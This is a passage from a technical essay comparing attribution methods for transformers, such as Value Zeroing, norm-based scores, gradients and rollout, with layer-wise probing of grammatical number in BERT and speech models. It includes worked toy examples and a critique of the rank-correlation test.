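|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | everything except the attention weights | 30% |
| Norm-based (2020) | both residual connections, both normalisations, feed-forward network | 75% |
| Norm-based (2021) | feed-forward network, second residual connection and normalisation | 43% |
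| ALTI | the same as the 2021 score | 43% |
| GlobEnc | direct effect of the feed-forward network | 43% |
| Value Zeroing | none, but it holds the attention weights fixed | 97% |

The scores in the last three rows before Value Zeroing agree only because the toy layer has no normalisation or feed-forward network and none of its vectors partly cancel each other. These scores count the residual vector (1.2, 0) toward the masked position, while Value Zeroing leaves that vector in place and doesn't count it. Cosine distance widens the gap further because, for small angles, it grows with the square of the angle, so a token that turns the hidden state twice as far gets about four times the score. The choice of cosine distance doesn't seem to explain the layer profiles, since Mohebbi and colleagues found the same pattern with Euclidean distance and with a distance based on ranks.

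Suppose the toy layer had a feed-forward network that cancelled the second number. Everything that "pictures" contributed would disappear before the end of the layer, so its Value Zeroing distance would fall from 0.2 to zero. Raw attention and the norm-based scores of 2020 and 2021 would stay the same, because they are computed from steps before the feed-forward network.

Removing the whole hidden state of "pictures", instead of zeroing only its value vector, would also remove the key computed from that state. The other attention weights would then rise, because softmax makes the weights sum to one. In the toy layer, the separator's weight would go from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86. The new hidden state would lack the contribution of "pictures" and contain more of the separator, so the distance would reflect both changes. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that such a score no longer describes the attention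 pattern of the original sentence.

Because Value Zeroing keeps the attention pattern fixed, it gives a token no credit for drawing attention away from other tokens. Dividing by the sum also hides how much the masked position takes in overall, so "pictures" can have a large share at a layer where that total is almost zero.

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applied the method beyond BERT, to models that read from left to right, measuring contributions at the position where the model is about to produce the target word.

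### Scores directed at the output

Output-directed methods treat everything above layer *ℓ* as one function *F*, which takes the hidden states after that layer and returns the score of the correct verb. The gradient ∂*F*/∂*hⱼ* has 768 numbers, and each says how fast the output changes with one number in the hidden state at position *j*. Gradient times input multiplies the two vectors number by number:

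*Gⱼ* = ∂*F*/∂*hⱼ* ⊙ *hⱼ*

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate as the input goes to zero. To get one score per token, Modarressi and colleagues take the norm ‖*Gⱼ*‖, and others average the absolute values. Both operations remove the sign, so a hidden state that favours "does" can score as high as one that favours "do".

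The current rate of change can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives *x* no credit, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *h′* to the actual hidden state. For the *k*-th number in the layer's hidden states, the score is

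IG*ₖ* = (*hₖ* − *h′ₖ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*h′* + *a*(*h* − *h′*))/∂*hₖ* d*a*

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In general, the scores add up to *F*(*h*) − *F*(*h′*), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

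The baseline is harder to choose inside the network than at its input. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a zero vector for text, but BERT would practically never produce an all-zero hidden state after layer 6, and the layers above it have not learned to handle one. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) contains a lemma that offers an alternative. The original input is moved towards the baseline input, and the path is the curve that the hidden states trace as this happens, so every point on it comes from the network's own lower layers. The two procedures can divide the credit differently because they follow different paths.

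DeepLift also uses a baseline, called the reference, but needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the actual input and the reference input, record how much each unit's value differs between the two, and pass the difference in the output backwards. If a unit's input has changed by 2 and its output by 1, DeepLift uses the ratio 1/2 where an ordinary gradient calculation would use the local slope. Multiplying these ratios from the output down to layer *ℓ* and then by the differences at that layer gives the scores, which again add up to the total change in the output. In the flat example, DeepLift also gives *x* the full credit of 1.

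Sundararajan and colleagues object that multiplying such ratios can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. They relied on formal requirements, such as equal scores for two such networks, because no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of disturbing the input. But formal requirements don't settle every case. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input with value 1. A method based on Shapley values, also well-founded, splits the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

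Both groups include scores computed from gradients. The gradient of token *i*'s new hidden state with respect to token *j*'s previous one is a context mixing score. Modarressi and colleagues took about two hours to compute such scores for 256 sentences, compared with five seconds for all their attention-based and norm-based scores. In the 2023 comparison, Mohebbi and colleagues took the gradient of the correct verb's score with respect to the hidden states at each layer, so their three gradient methods are output-directed.

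### Rollout

A context mixing score at layer 9 concerns the position of "pictures", whose hidden state already contains material from other words. It also misses information about "pictures" that arrives through a neighbour such as "Martha". Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces these routes back to the input tokens. It first averages each layer's attention matrix *A* with the identity matrix *I* to account for the residual connection, then multiplies the layers together:

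*Âℓ* = 0.5 *Aℓ* + 0.5 *I*, and *Rℓ* = *Âℓ* *Âℓ*₋₁ … *Â*₁

Suppose that, after the averaging, the masked position at layer 2 has weights of 0.4 on "Martha", 0.1 on "pictures" and 0.5 on itself. At layer 1, these three positions have weights of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 on "pictures". Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes, which gives "pictures" a score of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The weights at layer 2 alone give it a score of 0.1.

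Rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally. This is a simplification, and the mixing ratio of about 19% in BERT suggests that it overstates the role of attention. GlobEnc and ALTI keep the multiplication but replace *Â* with their own layer scores, which already include the residual connection. Even with these scores, rollout treats mixing as linear, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets rollout values as propagation through attention and not as the exact development of the hidden states. Rollout also does not make a score output-directed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates a token's contribution regardless of which answer the model favours.

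Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared its scores with the effect of replacing each word with an unknown token. Rollout's average correlation with this effect rose steadily from 0.32 at layer 1 to 0.71 at layer 6. Raw attention's correlation started at 0.69, fell to about −0.1 at layers 3 and 4, and recovered only to 0.29. On a sentiment model, where they used gradients as the reference, both methods' correlations stayed below 0.15 at every layer they reported.

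Rollout is useful for explaining the whole network but unsuitable for comparing individual layers. Its value at layer 9 also reflects layers 1 to 8, so a high score for "pictures" may come from a transfer at layer 4. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore removed rollout from GlobEnc and ALTI for the comparison with probing. This makes all the context mixing scores comparable, but it tests these two methods without a step their developers included.

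## The rank-correlation test and its results

Before anyone compared attribution scores with probes, researchers judged the scores by their rank correlation with a reference, usually another set of attribution scores computed from gradients.

### Gradients as the reference

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used gradients to test whether attention weights indicate which words a network relies on. Most of their networks were BiLSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions before a single attention step. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by the size of the output's gradient, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of word pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that come in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

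Average tau for the BiLSTM ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. It was higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, in a simpler network that processes each word on its own before the attention step. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states cause the difference, because each state may carry information from every word in the text, while a display of attention weights assigns each weight to one word. They took the low values as evidence against using attention weights as explanations, but warned against treating gradients as "ground truth".

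Later studies treated agreement with gradients as a goal for new methods. Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with both gradients and the effect of deleting words. On their agreement model, rollout's average correlation with the gradients rose from 0.22 at layer 1 to 0.54 at layer 6. They also introduced attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow they allow between a hidden state and an input word. Attention flow's correlation with the gradients reached 0.61 at layer 6. Modarressi and colleagues measured the faithfulness of GlobEnc by its correlation with gradient times input, which averaged 0.77 on sentiment, 0.78 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.72 on detecting hate speech.

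These figures are only as informative as the gradient scores behind them, and gradient methods often disagree. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using five datasets. Average tau between integrated gradients and DeepLift was only 0.05 to 0.22. Two gradient-based approximations of the same Shapley-value scores agreed no better, at 0.04 to 0.18. On a BiLSTM, integrated gradients and DeepLift agreed much more closely on some tasks, with a tau of up to 0.87, so the disagreement depends on the network. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar split outside language. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, some gradient methods agreed with one another and others did not.

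If two references differ this much, a new method that closely matches one of them will score poorly against the other. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single ideal ranking of the words exists and recommend that researchers stop judging attention-based explanations by their correlation with other attribution methods.

Mohebbi and colleagues cite this disagreement as a reason to use controlled tasks, in which grammar indicates which word should matter. The earlier studies ranked the words within each sentence and averaged the correlations over many sentences. Mohebbi and colleagues kept rank correlation, but their probing test ranks the layers of the network and gives one correlation for the whole dataset.

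### Spearman's rho by hand

The probing test uses Spearman's rho. For *n* layers without ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*ℓ* *d*(*ℓ*)² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d*(*ℓ*) is the difference between layer *ℓ*'s rank in one profile and its rank in the other. The result is the same as the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on the ranks. An invented network with five layers shows the arithmetic, with rank 1 for the lowest value:

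| Layer | Compression | Rank | Cue alignment | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.30 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so *ρ* = 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × 24) = 0.6. Raising the compression at layer 5 from 2.0 to 20 would not change *ρ*, because layer 5 would still rank highest. If cue alignment fell at every layer instead, its ranks would run from 5 down to 1, the squared differences would add up to 40, and *ρ* would be −1.

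Kendall's tau for the same table is 0.4, because seven of the ten pairs of layers are in the same order in both profiles and three are not. The tau values from the earlier studies are therefore not directly comparable with the rho values from the probing test.

### The sentences and the measurements

Mohebbi and colleagues took five datasets from BLiMP, covering three kinds of grammatical agreement. They chose datasets on which language models were already highly accurate, so that the models could be expected to have captured the relevant information. The examples below use a line for the gap:

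| Agreement | Example | Target / foil | Cue word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and antecedent | Many teenagers were helping ___. | themselves / herself | teenagers |
| Determiner and noun | Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums. | these / this | museums |
| Determiner and noun, with an adjective | Sara noticed ___ white hospitals. | these / this | hospitals |
| Subject and verb, with an attractor | The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne. | do / does | pictures |
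| Subject and verb | Kristen ___ fixed this chair. | has / have | Kristen |

A program for grammatical analysis located the target and the cue word in each sentence. The five datasets together supplied 4,276 sentences, which Mohebbi and colleagues divided into two halves of 2,138. They used one half only to train BERT further on choosing between the target and the foil. This fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 96% to 99%, and its purpose was to make sure that the masked position's hidden state took the cue word into account. They then ran the test on the other half, once with the original pre-trained BERT and once with the fine-tuned version:

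1. Label the hidden states at the masked position singular or plural, and use online coding to calculate the compression at each layer.
2. For each attribution method, scale the scores at each layer so that they are positive and add up to one, and average the cue alignment over the test sentences.
3. Calculate Spearman's rho between the compression profile and the cue alignment profile.

The probe has to handle all three kinds of agreement at once. "Plural" can mean that the gap needs "these", "themselves" or "do", and the cue word may be beside the gap or several words away. If BERT moves number to the gap at different layers for different constructions, the pooled profile blends these transfers. Separate profiles for each construction would have made the test more informative and shown whether one construction accounts for most of the correlation.

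Mohebbi and colleagues do not say how many layers they included in the correlation. It was probably 12, because context mixing happens only in layers 1 to 12, although they also plot the probe's result for layer 0. They give no p-values or confidence intervals, which matters for a correlation based on so few points.

### What the profiles looked like

In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. The two layers made number easier to read by similar amounts, even though the second rise is about twice as large. Compression has the message length in its denominator, so the same saving in bits raises it more when the message is already short. For 2,138 sentences, the message shrank from about 1,407 to 1,243 bits at layer 4, a saving of 164 bits, and from about 1,053 to 873 bits at layer 9, a saving of 180 bits.

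Mohebbi and colleagues report higher cue alignment at the same two layers. This match is more specific than the overall correlation because it concerns where the changes happen. But they found it by inspecting the profiles and did not test how often two unrelated profiles would share their most prominent layers.

The table below shows the correlations for all the methods and the results of the deletion test, which Mohebbi and colleagues ran as a separate check. Each cell gives the pre-trained model's result first and the fine-tuned model's second.

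| Method | Correlation with probing, across layers | Correlation with deletion effects, across words |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norm-based (2020) | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norm-based with residual connection | −0.35 / −0.24 | 0.03 / −0.05 |
| Norm-based with residual connection and normalisation (2021) | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
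| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 / −0.99 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 / −0.77 | 0.07 / 0.21 |
| DeepLift | −0.97 / −1.00 | 0.20 / 0.29 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation with probing in both versions of BERT, followed by the norm-based score of 2020. These are the only methods with clearly positive correlations, and neither attributes anything to the residual vector. The norm-based score leaves it out of the calculation, while Value Zeroing keeps it in the layer and measures only the effect of zeroing value vectors. Adding the residual connection to the norm-based score lowers its correlation from 0.52 to −0.35 in the pre-trained model, and the other methods that include it score between −0.12 and 0.17. How a method treats the residual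 connection therefore seems to matter a great deal for this test, but it can't be the whole explanation, since raw attention also attributes nothing to the residual vector and reaches only 0.10.

GlobEnc's correlation with probing is much lower than its correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 with gradient times input. Mohebbi and colleagues compared the scores with a probe instead and used them without rollout, so the low value cannot be attributed to the new reference alone. GlobEnc and ALTI also have identical correlations with probing in both models, perhaps because they break the layer down in similar ways, but their results in the deletion test differ considerably.

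The gradient methods have strongly negative correlations with the probe. DeepLift's value of −1.00 means that its scores rank the layers in exactly the reverse order to the probe's, since with twelve layers and no ties, even one swap between neighbouring layers would give −0.99 after rounding. Mohebbi and colleagues explain that compression rises through the layers, while the gradient methods give the cue word higher scores in layers closer to the input. They conclude that these methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers, but the correlations could also be negative because the two profiles measure different things.

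### Cue alignment and deletion as further checks

A method can correlate highly with probing while giving the cue word little credit. A score for "pictures" that rose steadily from 1% at layer 1 to 2% at layer 12 could match the probe's order perfectly. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore also examined the size of the cue alignment. Value Zeroing gave the cue word more credit than the other context mixing methods did across all layers, while raw attention did worse than random scores throughout. Under the norm-based score of 2021, BERT appeared unable to use the cue word at all, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of at least 96%.

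Mohebbi and colleagues repeated this check with average precision, which depends on how the tokens rank by score and not on the size of the scores. For a single cue token, average precision is one divided by its rank, so "pictures" gets 1 if it has the highest score in the sentence and 1/3 if it has the third highest. They report the correlation with probing only for the share of the total score, not for average precision.

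Both versions of the cue alignment check assume that BERT relies on the word that grammatically determines the correct answer. The deletion test, which Mohebbi and colleagues call blank-out, does not need that assumption. They replaced each word in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell, counting only the target and the foil as possible answers. They then ranked the words in each sentence by this effect and compared the ranking with each attribution method's scores for the whole network. They computed these scores by rollout for the context mixing methods and from the gradient at layer 0 for the gradient methods.

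Value Zeroing comes first again, with 0.26 and 0.31, but DeepLift is close behind at 0.20 and 0.29. DeepLift was at the bottom of the probing test, yet it comes second in this test, which is based on the network's output. Without error estimates, we can't tell whether Value Zeroing's lead of 0.02 in the fine-tuned model would hold on a different set of sentences.

All the correlations in the deletion test are low, partly because of what the test ranks. In most of these sentences one word settles the answer, so deleting any of the others should have little effect, and their order may come down to tiny differences. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the same weakness in their use of tau, since irrelevant words can add noise. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a sentence has 11 tokens, and that an attribution method and the deletion test both put "pictures" first but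 order the other ten tokens at random. The expected sum of squared differences for those ten is (10³ − 10) / 6 = 165, which gives

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × 165 / (11 × 120) = 0.25

Perfect agreement about the only important word would thus produce a correlation close to Value Zeroing's. Value Zeroing may find the right word nearly every time, but its low correlations don't show that it does.

### Other text models

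The appendix of *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* adds two more text models, RoBERTa and the generator from ELECTRA. Like BERT, they fill gaps using the words on both sides. Value Zeroing again had the best cue alignment in both the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions. But Mohebbi and colleagues repeated only this check, not the comparison with probing. The correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 both come from BERT. The second does not independently confirm the first, because the fine-tuned version started from the pre-trained one's weights.

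They note as limitations that they designed Value Zeroing specifically for transformers and evaluated it only on encoder models and text. They name speech and vision as the next areas to examine.

### The extension to speech

Later in the same year, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) published the speech experiments in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. They used French homophones, which resemble the gap in the BERT sentences. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so when a speech recognition model is transcribing "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), the noun's sound doesn't show whether to write the final "s". The model has to use the cue word "les", which sounds different from the singular "le".

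They collected 1,000 recordings of this kind in which the models had transcribed the cue and the target correctly. Two of the models, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, have only an encoder, which turns sound into hidden states and produces the transcription from them. The other three were versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper also has a decoder, which generates the text one token at a time and can use both the encoder's hidden states and the text it has already generated.

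A spoken word covers about 19 encoder positions on average, so they adapted Value Zeroing to zero the value vectors at all of the cue word's positions at once. They then averaged the resulting changes over the target word's positions. For probing, they used the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, instead of compression.

In XLSR-53, the cue word's contribution was highest in the middle layers, notably at layers 10, 12 and 15, and the probe's accuracy also spiked there, notably at layer 10. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the cue word's contribution was low and even across the layers. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the contribution rose slightly at layers 19 to 21, and the probe's accuracy jumped at layer 20.

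Mohebbi and colleagues compared these profiles by looking for matching peaks rather than calculating a rank correlation. This comparison is less precise than the one for BERT, because nobody had set in advance how high or how close together two peaks must be to count as a match. It is still useful, because a shared peak in the middle of a network is harder to explain by both profiles simply rising with depth. The speech study included no gradient methods, so it provides no further evidence about their negative correlations.

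The comparison has a practical limit in Whisper's decoder, where the probe's accuracy was close to 100%. Accuracy was very high even when the decoder had random weights, and Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the probe was recognising the word and inferring its number. When accuracy is close to its maximum and barely changes across layers, the ranking of the layers depends on very small differences, so a rank correlation would not be very informative.

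Removing the cue word gave clearer evidence. Silencing it in the recording made the encoder-only models much less confident in the correct spelling but hardly affected Whisper. Blanking it out in the text that the decoder had already written sharply reduced Whisper's confidence. This agreed with the Value Zeroing scores, which indicated that Whisper's decoder takes the noun's number mainly from its own text and not from the sound of the determiner.

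### Decoder-only and larger models

The published correlation covers only BERT. Whether it holds for larger models, or for the decoder-only transformers behind most current language models, is still an open question. The speech study includes a decoder but does not report a correlation. *CausalGym* (2024) evaluates interpretability methods, including linear probing, on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It measures how well each method can change a model's behaviour, so its results do not show whether attribution and probing profiles agree across layers.

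Repeating the test on a decoder-only model would also require different sentences. In both determiner datasets the cue word comes after the gap, as in "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", so a left-to-right model would have to predict "this" or "these" before processing "museums". One could reverse the task and have the model predict "museum" or "museums" after "these". The determiner would then be the cue word, and the probe would read number from the last position before the noun. But that position belongs to "these", so the probe could detect the plural at layer 0, before any information had moved between positions. An adjective between the two words, as in "these white hospitals", would avoid this problem.

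## Whether the two layer profiles measure the same thing

The correlations with probing can count against an attribution method only if a correct method would give the cue word high scores at the layers where the probe does well. Mohebbi and colleagues assume this when they treat the strongly negative correlations as evidence against the gradient methods. They interpret the gradient scores to mean that the masked position attends more to the cue word only in early layers, which the probe's rising profile seems to contradict.

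A gradient score at layer 9 estimates how much the verb still depends on the hidden state of "pictures" after that layer, not how much information the masked position receives from "pictures" at that layer. Once the subject's number has reached the masked position, the later layers no longer have to copy it from "pictures", so a correct output-directed score for "pictures" should fall. The probe at the masked position should improve for the same reason.

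BERT's design fixes both ends of these profiles. At layer 0, the choice of verb depends on the vector at "pictures", and the probe performs at chance. After layer 12, the choice doesn't depend on that vector at all, and the probe is at or near its highest accuracy. A correct output-directed score for the cue word therefore starts high and ends at zero, while the probe's accuracy rises. This is consistent with Hao and Linzen's results, in which edits at the subject's position changed the verb when made in early layers but not in the last ones.

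### A four-layer example

An invented four-layer network illustrates the problem. "Pictures" holds the subject's number from the start, and layer 2 copies it to the masked position. The other layers change nothing. After layer 4, the network uses the number at the masked position to choose between "do" and "does".

We know exactly how this network works, so we can write down the correct value of every measure. The verb's dependence on a position is 1 if reversing the number stored there after a given layer would change the verb, and 0 otherwise.

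| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | *ρ* with the probe's level | *ρ* with the probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's level at the masked position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Probe's gain at the masked position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Mixing from "pictures" into the masked position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Verb's dependence on "pictures" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |
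| Verb's dependence on the masked position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Tied layers share the average of their ranks, so *ρ* must be calculated by applying the ordinary correlation formula to the ranks. The probe's level has ranks 1, 3, 3, 3 and the mixing score has ranks 2, 4, 2, 2, both with an average of 2.5. The products of the two profiles' deviations from that average add up to 1 across the layers, and the squared deviations add up to 3 in each profile, so *ρ* = 1 / √(3 × 3) = 0.33. The verb's dependence on "pictures" has ranks 4, 2, 2, 2. The products of its deviations and the probe's add up to −3, and its squared deviations also add up to 3, so *ρ* = −1.

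Every value in the table is correct by construction. But in a test against the probe's level, the mixing score would get a mediocre rating and the output-directed score for "pictures" would get the worst possible one.

DeepLift also had a correlation of −1.00 in the fine-tuned BERT, but this doesn't show that its scores are accurate. The output-directed score of every word outside the masked position has to reach zero by layer 12, including that of the attractor "Martha". A method that scored "Martha" too high and "pictures" too low could show the same decline. The negative correlation is therefore very weak evidence for or against the accuracy of gradient methods. The deletion test provides better evidence because it compares their scores with actual changes in the output.

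### Levels and gains

The correct mixing score has a correlation of only 0.33 with the probe's level because the level is cumulative. Layers 3 and 4 of the invented network still have a level of 1, although no mixing happens there, because the residual connections carry the number forward. Comparing the mixing score with the probe's gain instead gives a correlation of 1. If every layer built its hidden states from scratch, the level would depend only on what that layer brought in, and the original premise would be much more reasonable. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's layers mostly preserve what was already at a position.

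The mismatch can even give a correct mixing score the same result as DeepLift. Suppose that the masked position takes in 4 units of information about number at layer 1, then 3, 2 and 1 units at the next three layers. A correct mixing score falls at every step while the probe's level rises from 4 to 7, 9 and 10, so their rank correlation is −1. The rank correlation between the mixing score and the probe's gain at each layer is 1. This correct mixing score would be judged unreliable by the reasoning that Mohebbi and colleagues apply to gradients.

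Kunz and Kuhlmann used gains to compare linguistic tasks, and researchers still plot them. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) trains probes on the final token's hidden state after each of 18 layers, in seven models with different mechanisms for moving information between positions. Its main plot shows each layer's accuracy minus the previous layer's, and a separate table lists the raw accuracies. Accuracy typically peaks in the middle layers and then declines, so many later gains are negative.

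Negative gains are hard to compare with context mixing scores, which can't fall below zero. A layer can make number harder to read without taking anything from "pictures". One way round this is a cumulative probe. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the version that Tenney and colleagues used in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. The probe for layer *ℓ* reads a mix of layers 0 to *ℓ*, with learned weights. If number is harder to read at layer 9 than at layer 8, the probe for layer 9 can keep most of the weight on layer 8, so performance should rarely drop. An increase then indicates that layer *ℓ* made something readable that the earlier layers had not. *Derivational Probing* cautions that Tenney and colleagues designed their measure to describe the broad order in which abilities appear, not to find the exact layer that builds a particular structure.

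We could also keep the probe's level and make the attribution score cumulative, as rollout does. When we apply rollout to the correct mixing scores of the invented network, "pictures" gets zero at layer 1 and the same positive value at layers 2 to 4, so rollout's correlation with the probe's level is 1. Mohebbi and colleagues left out rollout, so they compared single-layer scores with a probe that reads the accumulated result of all the layers so far.

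### Position and target

The output-directed score for "pictures" still doesn't match the probe when compared with the probe's gains, with which it correlates at −0.33. They differ because the probe reads the masked position, while the score is for the hidden state of "pictures". The last row of the table shows that the verb's dependence on the masked position matches the probe's level perfectly. A fairer test of the gradient methods would have been to check whether the masked position's share rises with the probe's results.

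Even at the same position, a probe and a score can differ because the probe's target is the number label and the score's target is the verb. In the invented network, a probe at "pictures" would read the number correctly after all four layers, since copying leaves the original in place. But the verb's dependence on the hidden state at "pictures" is 1 after layer 1 and 0 after each later layer. In BERT, a noun's number also stays decodable at the noun's own position in every layer. We couldn't calculate a rank correlation between the two profiles for the invented network here, because the probe's accuracy is the same after every layer and so doesn't rank the layers.

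Position also matters for mixing scores. Suppose that layer 2 copies the number from "pictures" to "of", and layer 3 copies it from "of" to the masked position. The probe's gain comes at layer 3, but direct mixing from "pictures" into the masked position is zero at every layer. A correct mixing score would credit "of" at layer 3, but cue alignment counts only credit to "pictures", so it would treat the correct score as a failure. This is a serious problem for BERT, where most information about number travels indirectly, according to Lasri and colleagues. Rollout handles this case better because it follows indirect routes.

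Direct mixing can also bring in information other than number. If a layer moves only the information that the subject is a kind of object, the hidden state at the masked position changes and Value Zeroing gives "pictures" a high score, but a probe for number would not improve. So we shouldn't expect a perfect correlation in a real network, even between a mixing score and probing gains.

### The case for the original test

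The best defence of the test is that Mohebbi and colleagues set out to judge context mixing scores and included gradient methods "for completeness". They call these methods unsuitable for identifying important tokens "in the context mixing process", but elsewhere acknowledge their relative success in explaining model decisions. They are right about the narrow claim on context mixing. In the invented network, someone who used the verb's dependence on "pictures" to find the layer that moves grammatical number would choose layer 1, when the correct answer is layer 2.

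This follows from what the scores measure, so no probe is needed to establish it. The broader claim that gradient methods are unreliable for layer-wise analysis doesn't follow, because an output-directed score is the right kind for a researcher who wants to know which positions the answer still depends on after each layer.

The jumps at layers 4 and 9 support Value Zeroing better than the correlation does, because a jump shows how much the probe's result improved at that layer. In the fine-tuned BERT, layer 9 shortened the probe's message by about 180 bits, compared with an average of just under 50 bits for layers 5 to 8, and cue alignment is also higher at layer 9. A rank correlation doesn't capture this match because it ignores the size of a jump. Mohebbi and colleagues found the same kind of evidence in the speech model XLSR-53, where both profiles peak at layer 10.

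Two layers are a small part of the profile, and the early layers may not follow the same pattern. Compression had reached 1.52 by layer 3. If it was about 1 at layer 0, as one would expect at the masked position, the first three layers shortened the message by about 730 bits. That is an average of 244 per layer, more than the saving at either layer 4 or layer 9. At least one of the first three layers would then have improved the readability of number more than layer 4 or layer 9 did, and a mixing score that tracks the transfer of number should be high there too. Correlating cue alignment with the bits saved at each layer would test this, and the measurements already exist.

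### Attributing to the probe's own score

Instead of comparing a probe with an attribution to some other quantity, one can make the probe's score the quantity to explain. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) in two small decoder-only models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. It works as follows:

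1. At each layer, average the last token's hidden states over examples that have the concept and over examples that lack it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the probe's direction *w*.
2. Define the probe score of a hidden state *h* as *S* = *w* · *h*.
3. Choose one layer for each concept, called the belief layer, where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply. Its accuracy must also be close to the best of any layer.
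4. Replace the feed-forward networks with a transcoder, an approximation that builds their output from many learned features, of which only a few are active at a time.
5. Trace the contributions to *S* back through these features, holding the attention weights and the normalisation fixed.

Palit and colleagues chose the steepest rise in accuracy over the highest accuracy because a layer with high accuracy may only be carrying the concept forward from earlier layers.

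However, the probe score can rise even when the two classes become no easier to separate, because it is a dot product and also grows when hidden states get longer. In Gemma, the belief layer for toxicity is 22, but probes can detect toxicity from the early layers on, and two features from the first layer carry most of the signal that predicts the probe's score. It therefore seems doubtful that the model first forms the concept at layer 22.

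To check the attributions, Palit and colleagues built a second set for each prompt that explains the score of the next token. They then removed the features found only in the probe's attribution, or only in the next token's, and measured both the probe score and whether the model's most likely next token changed. They used 50 prompts per concept. The results for Gemma were:

| Concept (belief layer) | Probe score, intact model | Probe-only features removed: score / next token changed | Output-only features removed: score / next token changed |
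|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.52 | 41.28 / 0% | 101.82 / 100% |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.31 | −12.11 / 0% | 28.70 / 100% |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.44 | −16.39 / 0% | −20.91 / 92% |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.87 | 29.84 / 25% | 41.84 / 100% |

For toxicity and sentiment, the features behind the probe's score are clearly different from those behind the next token. A correct attribution for the output would therefore give the probe's features little credit, and so would score poorly when tested against the probe. The output-only sets were 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, so the two removals were not equally severe, but this can't explain why the larger removal left the probe's score almost unchanged.

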